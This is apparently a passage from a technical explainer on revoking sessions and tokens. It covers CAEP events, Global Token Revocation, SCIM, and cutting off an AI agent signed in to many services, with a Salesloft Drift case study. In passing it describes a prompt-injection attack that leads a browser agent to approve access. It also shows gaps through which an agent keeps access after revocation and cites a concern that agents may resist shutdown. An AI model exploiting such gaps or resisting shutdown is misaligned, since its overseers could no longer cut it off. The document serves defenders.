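The provider can push each event to an address on the application's server, much as it would send a logout token. Alternatively, the application's server can poll the provider and collect any waiting events. Polling only requires outgoing connections, so an internal application behind a firewall can use it even though it can't accept back-channel logout messages.

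An application that polls every five minutes may respond to an event up to five minutes late. It can avoid most of that delay with long polling, in which the provider keeps the request open until an event arrives or a time limit passes. The application still has to poll reliably, because the provider may discard events that go uncollected for too long.

In either method, an acknowledgement shows only that the event arrived. Under *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues), the application should validate the event, store it and reply with status 202, "Accepted", before doing anything else with it. The employee's session may still be open at that moment. A 200 reply in back-channel logout is stronger evidence, because it reports that the application has ended the session.

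In *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, Backman, Jones and colleagues likewise recommend that a polling application acknowledge an event before acting on it. They also forbid the application to use the acknowledgement mechanism to report later errors, such as a database fault that prevented it from deleting the session. An acknowledgement therefore doesn't confirm that the session ended. A successful verification event doesn't confirm that the application can end sessions either, because it tests only delivery and signature checking.

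Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define two events that could supply better evidence. An application can send session-established when it opens a session and session-presented when it detects one in use. These events would also give the identity provider an inventory of sessions it cannot otherwise detect. If a session-presented event for the intruder's old session arrived at 10:40, the security team would have evidence that the revocation had failed. Its absence would prove nothing, however, and the July draft of the interoperability profile requires neither event.

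### Why the application still decides

All of this can happen without a user logging out. A session-revoked event can result from an automatic rule, as in the example, or from an analyst deciding to end someone's sessions by hand. CAEP also has events for a changed password, a device that no longer meets company rules and a change in a user's risk level. The expenses application might end all of an employee's sessions after a session-revoked event but, if the employee's risk level rises to HIGH, only ask for a new login before approvals.

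The application does not have to act on an event it receives. Events are carried in signed messages called security event tokens (SETs), and Backman and colleagues write that "SETs are not commands". Recipients may ignore any that don't interest them. The framework lets each deployment choose how to treat events, from information only to mandatory enforcement.

This freedom is useful because the sender's rule may have misclassified a company VPN connection as a trip abroad, or the application may be in the middle of a payment run that ending the session would interrupt. An application that accepts events from several companies also has reason to limit what each company can do to the application's users. After a confirmed theft, though, the customer needs the session to end every time. A customer who relies on these events should agree with the application's vendor beforehand that enforcement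 is mandatory, and then test it.

### Global Token Revocation

A request that defines its expected result would remove much of this uncertainty. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes an address at which an application's authorization server, the part that issues its tokens, accepts requests to revoke everything a user holds. The caller can be an identity provider or a tool that a security team uses to manage incidents. Apart from the credentials that authenticate the caller, a request contains only the user's identifier:

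```
POST /global-token-revocation
{
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "email",
    "email": "employee@example.com"
  }
}
```

The server must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require the user to authenticate again before it issues new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens where it can. Parecki contrasts this with back-channel logout, which normally leaves tokens with offline_access valid, and notes that the request works equally well for users who signed in through SAML. The request also covers tokens that the identity provider cannot revoke because the application issued them, such as a refresh token that the company's chat application gave to an AI agent.

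If an API accepts self-contained access tokens without checking them against a record, the server may have no way to revoke them, but the draft still allows it to report success. An agent with a one-hour token could keep using the API for up to an hour after the request.

Parecki mentions that the user should end up logged out of all devices, but none of the three listed requirements covers session cookies. A developer could revoke every token and meet all three requirements, yet leave the employee's browser session open.

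A successful request returns status 204, which means only that revocation has begun. The February 2026 revision added an optional completion report, a session-revoked event that the application sends back to the caller once it has revoked all the tokens.

Anyone who can send these requests can lock out a company's users, so Parecki recommends that the identity provider sign a token for each request. The token should expire after about five minutes. It names the exact address the request is sent to, so it can't be used at any other application.

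The IETF lists Parecki's draft as expired and archived, with a last update on 28 August 2026. It was an individual proposal that no working group had adopted, and it has no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. A new revision could revive it.

### Okta's Universal Logout

Okta, where Parecki works, uses the draft in a product feature. According to Okta's *Universal Logout*, the feature ends a user's sessions and revokes their tokens in supported applications when Okta's threat detection identifies a change in risk. An administrator can also trigger it manually from the user's risk profile.

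In 2024, Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* required generic SAML and OpenID Connect applications to support Global Token Revocation. For well-known products, an administrator instead gives Okta credentials for the application, and Okta calls the vendor's administrative interface.

Okta documents some applications as having full support and lists those with partial support separately. In May 2026, Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* included these in the full list:

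| Application | Interface named in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Box | creates a job to terminate the user's sessions |
| Dropbox for Business | lists the member's devices, then revokes their sessions in a batch |
| Google Workspace and Google Cloud | signs the user out of both |
| PagerDuty | deletes all OAuth delegations |
| Salesforce | works on session records called AuthSession |

Cerby, Island.io, Salto, Sastrify and Slack are also on that list, though Slack has a restriction. Okta warns that the applications listed as "full" differ in implementation, permissions and behaviour. Box's interface, for example, creates a job, so it may reply before the sessions have ended. Administrators should test an old cookie, a phone app and a refresh token separately in each product.

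An application can lack support for a logout protocol and still offer another way to end sessions. Google Workspace reportedly did not accept SAML logout requests in 2021, but an administrator, or Okta on the administrator's behalf, can sign a user out through Google's own interface.

Okta can also sign users out of their devices, but more slowly. According to Okta's *Universal Logout supported apps and devices*, each device checks for the sign-out command every 15 minutes on a best-effort basis and needs an active connection, so a stolen laptop that is kept offline will never receive it.

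### Disabling the account through SCIM

Many companies already send applications a different message when someone leaves. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard with which an identity provider creates, updates and disables accounts in other applications. To disable the employee's account, the provider sends the expenses application a change to her user record:

```
PATCH /scim/v2/Users/1042
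{
  "schemas": ["urn:ietf:params:scim:api:messages:2.0:PatchOp"],
  "Operations": [
    {"op": "replace", "path": "active", "value": false}
  ]
}
```

A successful SCIM reply shows that the application changed the record. SCIM leaves the exact meaning of "active" to the application and doesn't require it to end sessions or revoke tokens. An application might check the value only at sign-in, in which case anyone already signed in is unaffected. Even deleting the account may not end the session, as the FortiSandbox flaw showed.

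Re-enabling the account can make a stolen cookie usable again. Suppose the administrator disables the employee's account at 10:30 because of a stolen cookie and enables it again at 14:00, after the employee has changed her password. The cookie is valid until the next morning, so the thief may be able to use it again from 14:00 until then.

| What the application does | Stolen cookie at 11:00 | Stolen cookie at 14:05 |
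|---|---|---|
| Checks the account only at sign-in | works | works |
| Checks the account on every request but keeps its sessions | refused | works |
| Deletes sessions when it disables the account | refused | refused |

An administrator who tests the cookie only while the account is disabled cannot tell the second application from the third. Refresh tokens and API keys need the same test because the application may check them in a different part of its code. Some identity providers send SCIM changes on a schedule, which adds a delay before the application disables anything.

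Unlike a logout message, SCIM can stop an intruder from logging back in with a password that the application itself stores.

An application's own "end all sessions" interface acts directly on the session records and leaves the account usable, so the employee, or an intruder who still has the password, can sign in again at once. After a compromise, an administrator may therefore need to disable the account as well as end its sessions. Each vendor also designs its own interface, so a company with 20 applications may need 20 sets of administrator credentials and a script for each. Those credentials are valuable to an attacker and need protection.

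### Adoption and tests

Companies now sell products that send shared signals. SailPoint makes software for managing employees' access. Its *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a transmitter that sends session revocation events when a person's record meets set conditions, such as a change of employment status. Kolide checks whether employees' devices are secure, and its *SSF Streams* explains how to send the results to other security products by push or poll.

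These examples provide little information about relying applications, which have to receive the events and end the sessions. A product that supports the framework also may not act on session-revoked events. The July 2026 draft of the interoperability profile requires a product to support only one of three uses: session revocation, credential changes or device compliance. A product could therefore comply while only reporting insecure laptops.

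Vendors have tested their products against one another, including at an OpenID Foundation event during a Gartner conference in London in March 2025. Such tests can show that a transmitter and a receiver exchange events correctly under prepared conditions. They don't measure how often applications end sessions for ordinary customers, and no public study appears to have measured this as of October 2026.

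In 2025, the OpenID Foundation's IPSIE working group (Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise) outlined levels of session control. At the lowest level, an application would follow a session end time set by the identity provider, a feature OpenID Connect currently lacks. Higher levels would let the provider terminate sessions and have both sides exchange signals about changes. Separate levels would cover account creation and removal. The details may have changed since. The group aims to give customers a clearer requirement, and the approach is promising because a customer could name a level in a contract instead of asking whether a product "supports single sign-on".

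### The signals side by side

| Signal | Who sends it | What it names | What it leaves to the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session-revoked event | an identity provider or another security service with a stream | a session, a user, a device or a combination | whether to act, and which of its sessions match |
| Global Token Revocation | an identity provider or an incident management tool | a user | browser sessions, and access tokens it cannot revoke |
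| Okta's Universal Logout | Okta, after a risk change or an administrator's decision | a user | which sessions and tokens its own interface ends |
| SCIM deactivation | an identity provider or other account management system | a user account | the meaning of "active", and all existing sessions and tokens |
| The application's own interface | an administrator or a script with administrator credentials | a user, a device or a session, depending on the product | whether phone tokens and API keys count as sessions |

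## Cutting off an agent that is signed in to many services

An AI agent may hold several of the credentials described so far, and ending its session at the identity provider affects each of them differently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation whitepaper, describes revocation as largely unsolved where agents pass their permissions on to other agents. Revocation is easier inside one company with one identity provider, but an administrator there still has to find out how the agent gains access to each service before she can cut it off.

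### Four kinds of access

Some agents operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on attacks against such agents, defines their session as the browser state, including cookies, that authenticates their requests as the user. *Mind the Web* (2025) classifies them by where the browser runs. An agent may start a clean browser on the user's computer, without the user's cookies or saved passwords, or work in a remote browser, where some products keep logins between sessions. Either way, someone has to sign in again in the new browser, which gives the agent its own identity-provider session and application cookies. If that identity-provider session is ended, the agent needs a new login to open further applications, but it stays signed in to those it has already opened unless they act on a logout message.

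Other agents share a person's account. An agent that runs as a browser extension uses the employee's live sessions, so an application receives the same cookie whether she or the agent clicked. An agent can also sign in elsewhere with her password. South writes that a browser agent's actions are nearly impossible to tell from its user's. A logout at the identity provider may therefore sign out the employee along with the agent.

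An agent's refresh tokens with offline access normally remain valid after a logout, so the administrator has to revoke them separately. Authlete, a service for building identity providers, warns developers that its interface for creating logout tokens does not revoke any other tokens.

An agent may have its own service credentials, such as a client secret, an API key or a certificate, and no identity-provider session for a logout to end. The administrator then has to disable the credentials wherever a service checks them, which for API keys usually means in each application. Short-lived certificates that software renews automatically are easier to handle, because the agent loses access soon after the renewals stop. Some newer token formats are harder, because an agent can make a restricted copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. South sees no clear way to pass a revocation on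 to such copies immediately.

| How the agent gets in | What identity-provider logout does | What else the administrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own browser and cookies | ends the identity-provider session, and application sessions where a logout message works | end the remaining application sessions |
| A person's account | the same, but may also sign the person out | single out the agent's session, or accept the interruption |
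| Refresh tokens with offline access | normally nothing | revoke the tokens |
| Its own service credentials | nothing | disable the credentials at every service that accepts them |

One agent can appear in several rows. An agent that sorts the employee's receipts might use the expenses website through a browser, read her calendar with a refresh token and post to the company chat with an API key.

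### Signing out the agent without the person

Suppose the employee is signed in on her laptop while an agent uses her account from a rented server. The administrator has the identity provider send the expenses application a logout token with the employee's sub and no sid. This token covers every session under the account, so it stops the agent and any other agents using the account, but it also signs out the employee, who may lose a half-finished claim.

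An agent that signed in from the rented server has a different sid from the employee's laptop session, so a logout token with that sid can end the agent's session alone, as long as the application stored the sid at sign-in. But an agent running as an extension in the employee's own browser shares her cookies and therefore her sid, so a logout message that cuts off the agent also signs her out. The administrator can remove the extension without signing the employee out, but this does not affect any cookies the agent has copied elsewhere.

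The administrator also has to recognise the agent's session. The network address of a rented server may identify it, but an agent in a clean browser on the employee's laptop has the same address as her own session. If the administrator ends the wrong session, the agent stays signed in. If the administrator is unsure, it is safer to use sub and let the employee sign in again with a new password.

*VERA* (2026), a paper on revocation for agents that work across companies, sets the stricter requirement that a revocation should name only the withdrawn delegation, not a whole credential or user. OpenID Connect logout cannot do this. South recommends access tokens that identify the user in `sub` and the agent in another claim, such as `act`. An identity provider could copy `act` into a logout token, but applications must ignore claims they don't understand, so most would probably read only `sub`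 and end all of the employee's sessions.

Token revocation can be more precise if the agent has its own client identifier, because the identity provider can then revoke the refresh tokens it issued to that client without affecting the employee's other applications.

Giving the agent its own account from the start is simpler. A logout by sub then affects only the agent, and the company can tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs. The company also has to decide what the agent may do, instead of letting it inherit all of the employee's permissions. South expects companies in the near term to treat agents much like existing service accounts, with added information about the model and its provider. The whitepaper also describes a draft extension to SCIM that would give each agent its own record, so that a company could remove an agent from its applications the same way it removes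 a departing employee.

### Twelve applications at 10:30

In this hypothetical case, the agent uses the employee's account through a browser on a rented server. It signed in at 09:00, which created a separate identity-provider session, and immediately opened 12 applications. Three accept back-channel logout, two accept only front-channel logout, two accept SAML logout through the browser, and five accept no logout messages.

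Eleven of the applications end their sessions after 24 hours. The twelfth, one of the five without logout, has only a one-hour idle timeout, and the agent sends every application a request each minute.

The agent also holds two refresh tokens. The identity provider issued one for the calendar at 09:00, with the offline_access scope and a 30-day lifetime. The company's chat application, one of the three with back-channel logout, issued the other with no expiry date.

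At 10:30 an administrator ends the agent's identity-provider session from her own computer. The provider sends logout tokens to the three back-channel applications, and all three act on them.

| What the agent holds | Ends at once | Survives | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-provider session | 1 | 0 | |
| Sessions with back-channel logout | 3 | 0 | |
| Sessions with front-channel logout only | 0 | 2 | 22.5 hours |
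| Sessions with SAML logout through the browser | 0 | 2 | 22.5 hours |
| Sessions with no logout method | 0 | 5 | four for 22.5 hours, one for as long as the agent stays active |
| Calendar refresh token | 0 | 1 | almost 30 days |
| Chat application's own refresh token | 0 | 1 | until someone revokes it in the chat application |

Nine of the 12 application sessions survive, even though every message the provider sent succeeded. The chat application has ended the agent's web session, but the agent can still read and post messages through the API.

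If both SAML applications accepted SOAP messages and the provider sent them, seven sessions would survive. To end as many sessions as possible through logout alone, someone would have to open the logout page in the agent's browser. If no cookie setting or unresponsive server interfered, the two front-channel and two SAML sessions would also end, and only the sessions at the five applications with no logout method would survive.

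In 22.5 hours, an agent can send each application another 1,350 requests at one a minute, or 810,000 at ten a second. South therefore suggests limiting credentials by number of operations as well as by time. A limit of 200 operations might stop an agent before anyone noticed a problem, but it could also interrupt legitimate work.

Suppose the administrator has a command for each of the 12 applications, sent as a logout message or through the application's own interface, and each command has a 90% chance of working. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or 28%. On average, 1.2 applications would stay open. Each command would need a 99.1% chance of working to give a 90% chance of closing all 12.

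Testing improves these odds. If the administrator detects every failure and tries once more, again with a 90% chance of success, each application has a 99% chance of closing, and the chance that all 12 close is 89%. This assumes that the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. An application with a wrong logout address will fail both times, so the second attempt should use a different method.

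### An order for the steps

The order below follows from how the credentials depend on one another. The administrator first removes whatever can create new access, then the access it has already created.

1. Block new sign-ins. She disables the agent's account at the identity provider. If the agent shares a person's account, she changes the password and removes any second factor the agent can use, such as codes sent to a mailbox it reads. She also denies the agent new grants under the provider's policy.
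2. End the identity-provider sessions, including any at a broker. The agent's browser can then no longer open applications silently.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens that the identity provider issued, including those with offline access, and disable the agent's client secret there if it has one.
4. Send logout messages and revocation signals to every application that accepts them. If the agent has its own account, these should use sub.
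5. Use each application's own interface to end the remaining sessions and revoke API keys and tokens that the application issued itself. She also looks for anything the agent set up there that could act later, such as a scheduled payment or a connection to another service.
6. Test that the old sessions and tokens no longer work.

Some products combine several of these steps in one command. The last part of step 5 is easy to overlook. *The Agent Clicks Approve* describes an attack in which text planted on one website leads a browser agent to approve an access request on another, although its task never mentioned that access. An agent tricked this way may have given an outsider a token that nobody at the company knows about.

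Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a shutdown procedure that starts the same way. It first prevents anyone from issuing new authority under the permission being withdrawn, then has each service refuse the old authority and account for work already under way. South also begins at the identity provider, by deleting the agent's identity, and then signals all the connected services.

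It seems better to disable the account first and delete it only after the final test. With some providers, deletion may erase the list of applications that the agent used, which the administrator needs for steps 4 and 5. The account should still be deleted eventually, because a revoked agent may keep its registration and trust relationships, which South calls a dormant but persistent threat.

The administrator may have a good reason to change the order of the steps. For example, if the agent is sending payments from one application, she should end that session first and end it again after step 3. She should also repeat the logout messages a few minutes later, because a sign-in already under way at the cut-off can finish after the first message arrives.

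### Clearing the applications first

If an administrator ends the application sessions first, the agent can sign back in to those applications through its identity-provider session. In the 12-application case, if she takes two minutes to find and end each session and leaves the identity provider until last, the agent can keep signing back in for about 24 minutes.

| Time | Administrator | Agent |
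|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | ends the expenses session | |
| 10:31 | | opens expenses again without a password |
| 10:32 to 10:52 | ends the other 11 sessions, one every two minutes | opens each one again within a minute |
| 10:54 | ends the identity-provider session | loses the three back-channel applications and keeps nine |

The agent does not have to plan any of this, because its browser goes through the silent sign-in automatically whenever it requests a page.

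The administrator has worked for 24 minutes, and the agent can now stay signed in slightly longer than before. Its old 24-hour sessions would have ended at 09:00 the next morning, but the new ones started later and can last until as late as 10:53.

If she blocks new sign-ins and ends the identity-provider session at 10:30, the three back-channel applications end their sessions immediately. She can then start on the other nine at 10:32 and end the last session at 10:48. The agent's browser still goes to the identity provider after each session ends, but the provider blocks the sign-in.

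The first two steps also depend on each other. Ending the agent's identity-provider session before changing the employee's password may achieve nothing, because an agent that has stored the password can sign in again immediately. Similarly, an agent that loses an access token but keeps the refresh token can obtain a new access token within seconds.

### Testing that old access fails

An agent can keep working even after an administrator has completed every step to cut it off and received a success message for each. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) deliberately produced this situation in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Their system had eight gateways, which checked an agent's tool calls against a stored record of what the agent was allowed to do. Two receivers accepted revocation events, and each passed them to four of the gateways.

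In each round, the researchers logged a user out at Keycloak, which sent session-revoked events to both receivers. They then tried 225 calls that would each write a file or a database row. In normal operation, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers next blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the event, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. After the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call again.

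The results were identical in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built systems. Of 225 calls, 112 got through because the isolated receiver served half the gateways by design, so this share is not an estimate of how often such faults happen.

Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent that used GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. They ran ten tasks twice and logged the user out after the agent's first call. When the gateways enforced the logout, the agent tried 31 more calls in total, and all of them failed. When the receivers had stored the logout but the gateways did not enforce it, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or a database.

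The administrator can test the 12 applications in a similar way, by presenting the agent's old credentials and checking that each application refuses them. If she controls the agent's server, she can stop the agent, keep a protected copy of its browser data and use the old cookies to request a harmless page from each application. She should test API tokens and refresh tokens separately.

A refusal can have another cause, e.g. the application may be down or may block the address she is testing from. She therefore also needs a control, such as a test account that nobody has signed out, whose cookie should still work from the same address. It helps to repeat the test after caches have expired and applications have collected waiting events. If she plans to enable the account again, she should retest the old cookies after doing so.

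An administrator without access to the agent's server may not have the agent's cookies, but she can search each application's logs for requests made under the agent's session after the cut-off. A successful request proves that the access survived. If there are no such requests, the access may still have survived, because the agent or an intruder may be waiting to use it.

Zhu and Wang's procedure has three possible results: the old authority can no longer act, it can still act, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout or missing reply counts as insufficient evidence. An administrator could similarly mark the session in each of her 12 applications as closed, open, or unknown, and treat each unknown session as open until it must have expired.

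### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, which customers had connected to Salesforce and other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

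Three first-hand accounts describe what happened. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the investigation by Google and its security company Mandiant. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), an affected customer, published a detailed timeline. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the vendor's notices.

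| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker has access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub |
| Later | The attacker enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 12 August | First login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the integration's credential |
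| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

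According to these accounts, the attacker used the Drift connection's credentials, so did not need an employee's session at a customer's identity provider. If Cloudflare had signed every employee out on 12 August, the attacker's login to Salesforce would almost certainly have kept working. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) adds that the tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection, so an intrusion there also exposed customers' Salesforce data.

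The services that accepted the tokens and the vendor that held them had the relevant controls. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It could not do the same for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect other services had to revoke each key themselves in the application that had issued it. After finding that the attacker had also used the tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of accounts, Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.

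Larsen and colleagues told affected organisations to review every service connected to Drift, revoke and replace its credentials, and reset the passwords of associated accounts. They also recommended setting session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session could last. Cloudflare went further and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions, partly to stop the attacker from returning through old sessions. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, but still replaced all Drift-related secrets and revoked all the trust relationships.

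Even a correct revocation could not undo the thefts. Cloudflare last saw the attacker on 17 August, three days before the revocation. The stolen support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers or staff had presumably pasted into them. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of these tokens but replaced them all. An administrator who cuts off an agent also has to check which passwords and keys the agent could read, since revoking the agent's access does not disable them.

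The Drift case is a useful guide to agents even though, as far as these accounts show, the chatbot itself did nothing wrong. This is because an agent that connects to many services needs the same kind of long-lived tokens, and its vendor may store them for hundreds of customers in one place. Each customer then needs a list of the services it has connected and a way to revoke the tokens at each one without waiting for the vendor.

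### Stopping the agent's process

If an agent ran on one machine and its credentials never left that machine, stopping the program is enough to cut it off, because a stopped program cannot act. This takes seconds and makes all these steps unnecessary.

Some systems are designed so that turning off an agent also revokes the credentials the system issued. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and issues new credentials whenever the sandbox restarts, which invalidates the old ones. If an operator deletes the sandbox, a frozen agent in it can't resume. However, a cookie the agent received from an outside website may remain valid.

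In most other arrangements, the credentials remain valid after the program stops. An application checks the cookie or token in a request and usually cannot tell whether the agent is still running. Anyone who copied the agent's cookies can keep using them from another computer, as the attackers did with Drift's tokens. Taking Drift offline in August would have left the copied tokens valid. Stopping the process also doesn't stop a second copy of the agent, or prevent someone from later restarting a saved image of its server with the cookies still in place.

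The agent may also have started work in other services. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that queues a message in another service and makes a reservation there. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end, but the other service still processes the message and completes the reservation. In the company's case, a payment that the agent scheduled at 10:29 could still leave the bank at noon.

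Zhu and Wang tested this with simulated services. An action the agent had already scheduled went through in two runs where they only cancelled the task and in one where they only withdrew its permission at the source. It failed in two runs where the receiving service also checked for withdrawn permissions at the moment of the action. The tests were few and used no real services, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't establish how common the problem is.

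Stopping the process can also be difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's concerns that shutting down an agent may cause large losses if much depends on it, that the agent may resist, and that each of its sub-agents may need separate action. Revoking access at the identity provider and the applications does not require the agent's cooperation.

The administrator should normally stop the agent and also end its sessions in each application. Stopping the agent limits the damage while she works through the applications, and a second person can do it while she blocks new sign-ins. They should avoid deleting the agent's server at this stage, because its browser data may be the best record of where the agent was signed in and contains the cookies she needs for the final test.
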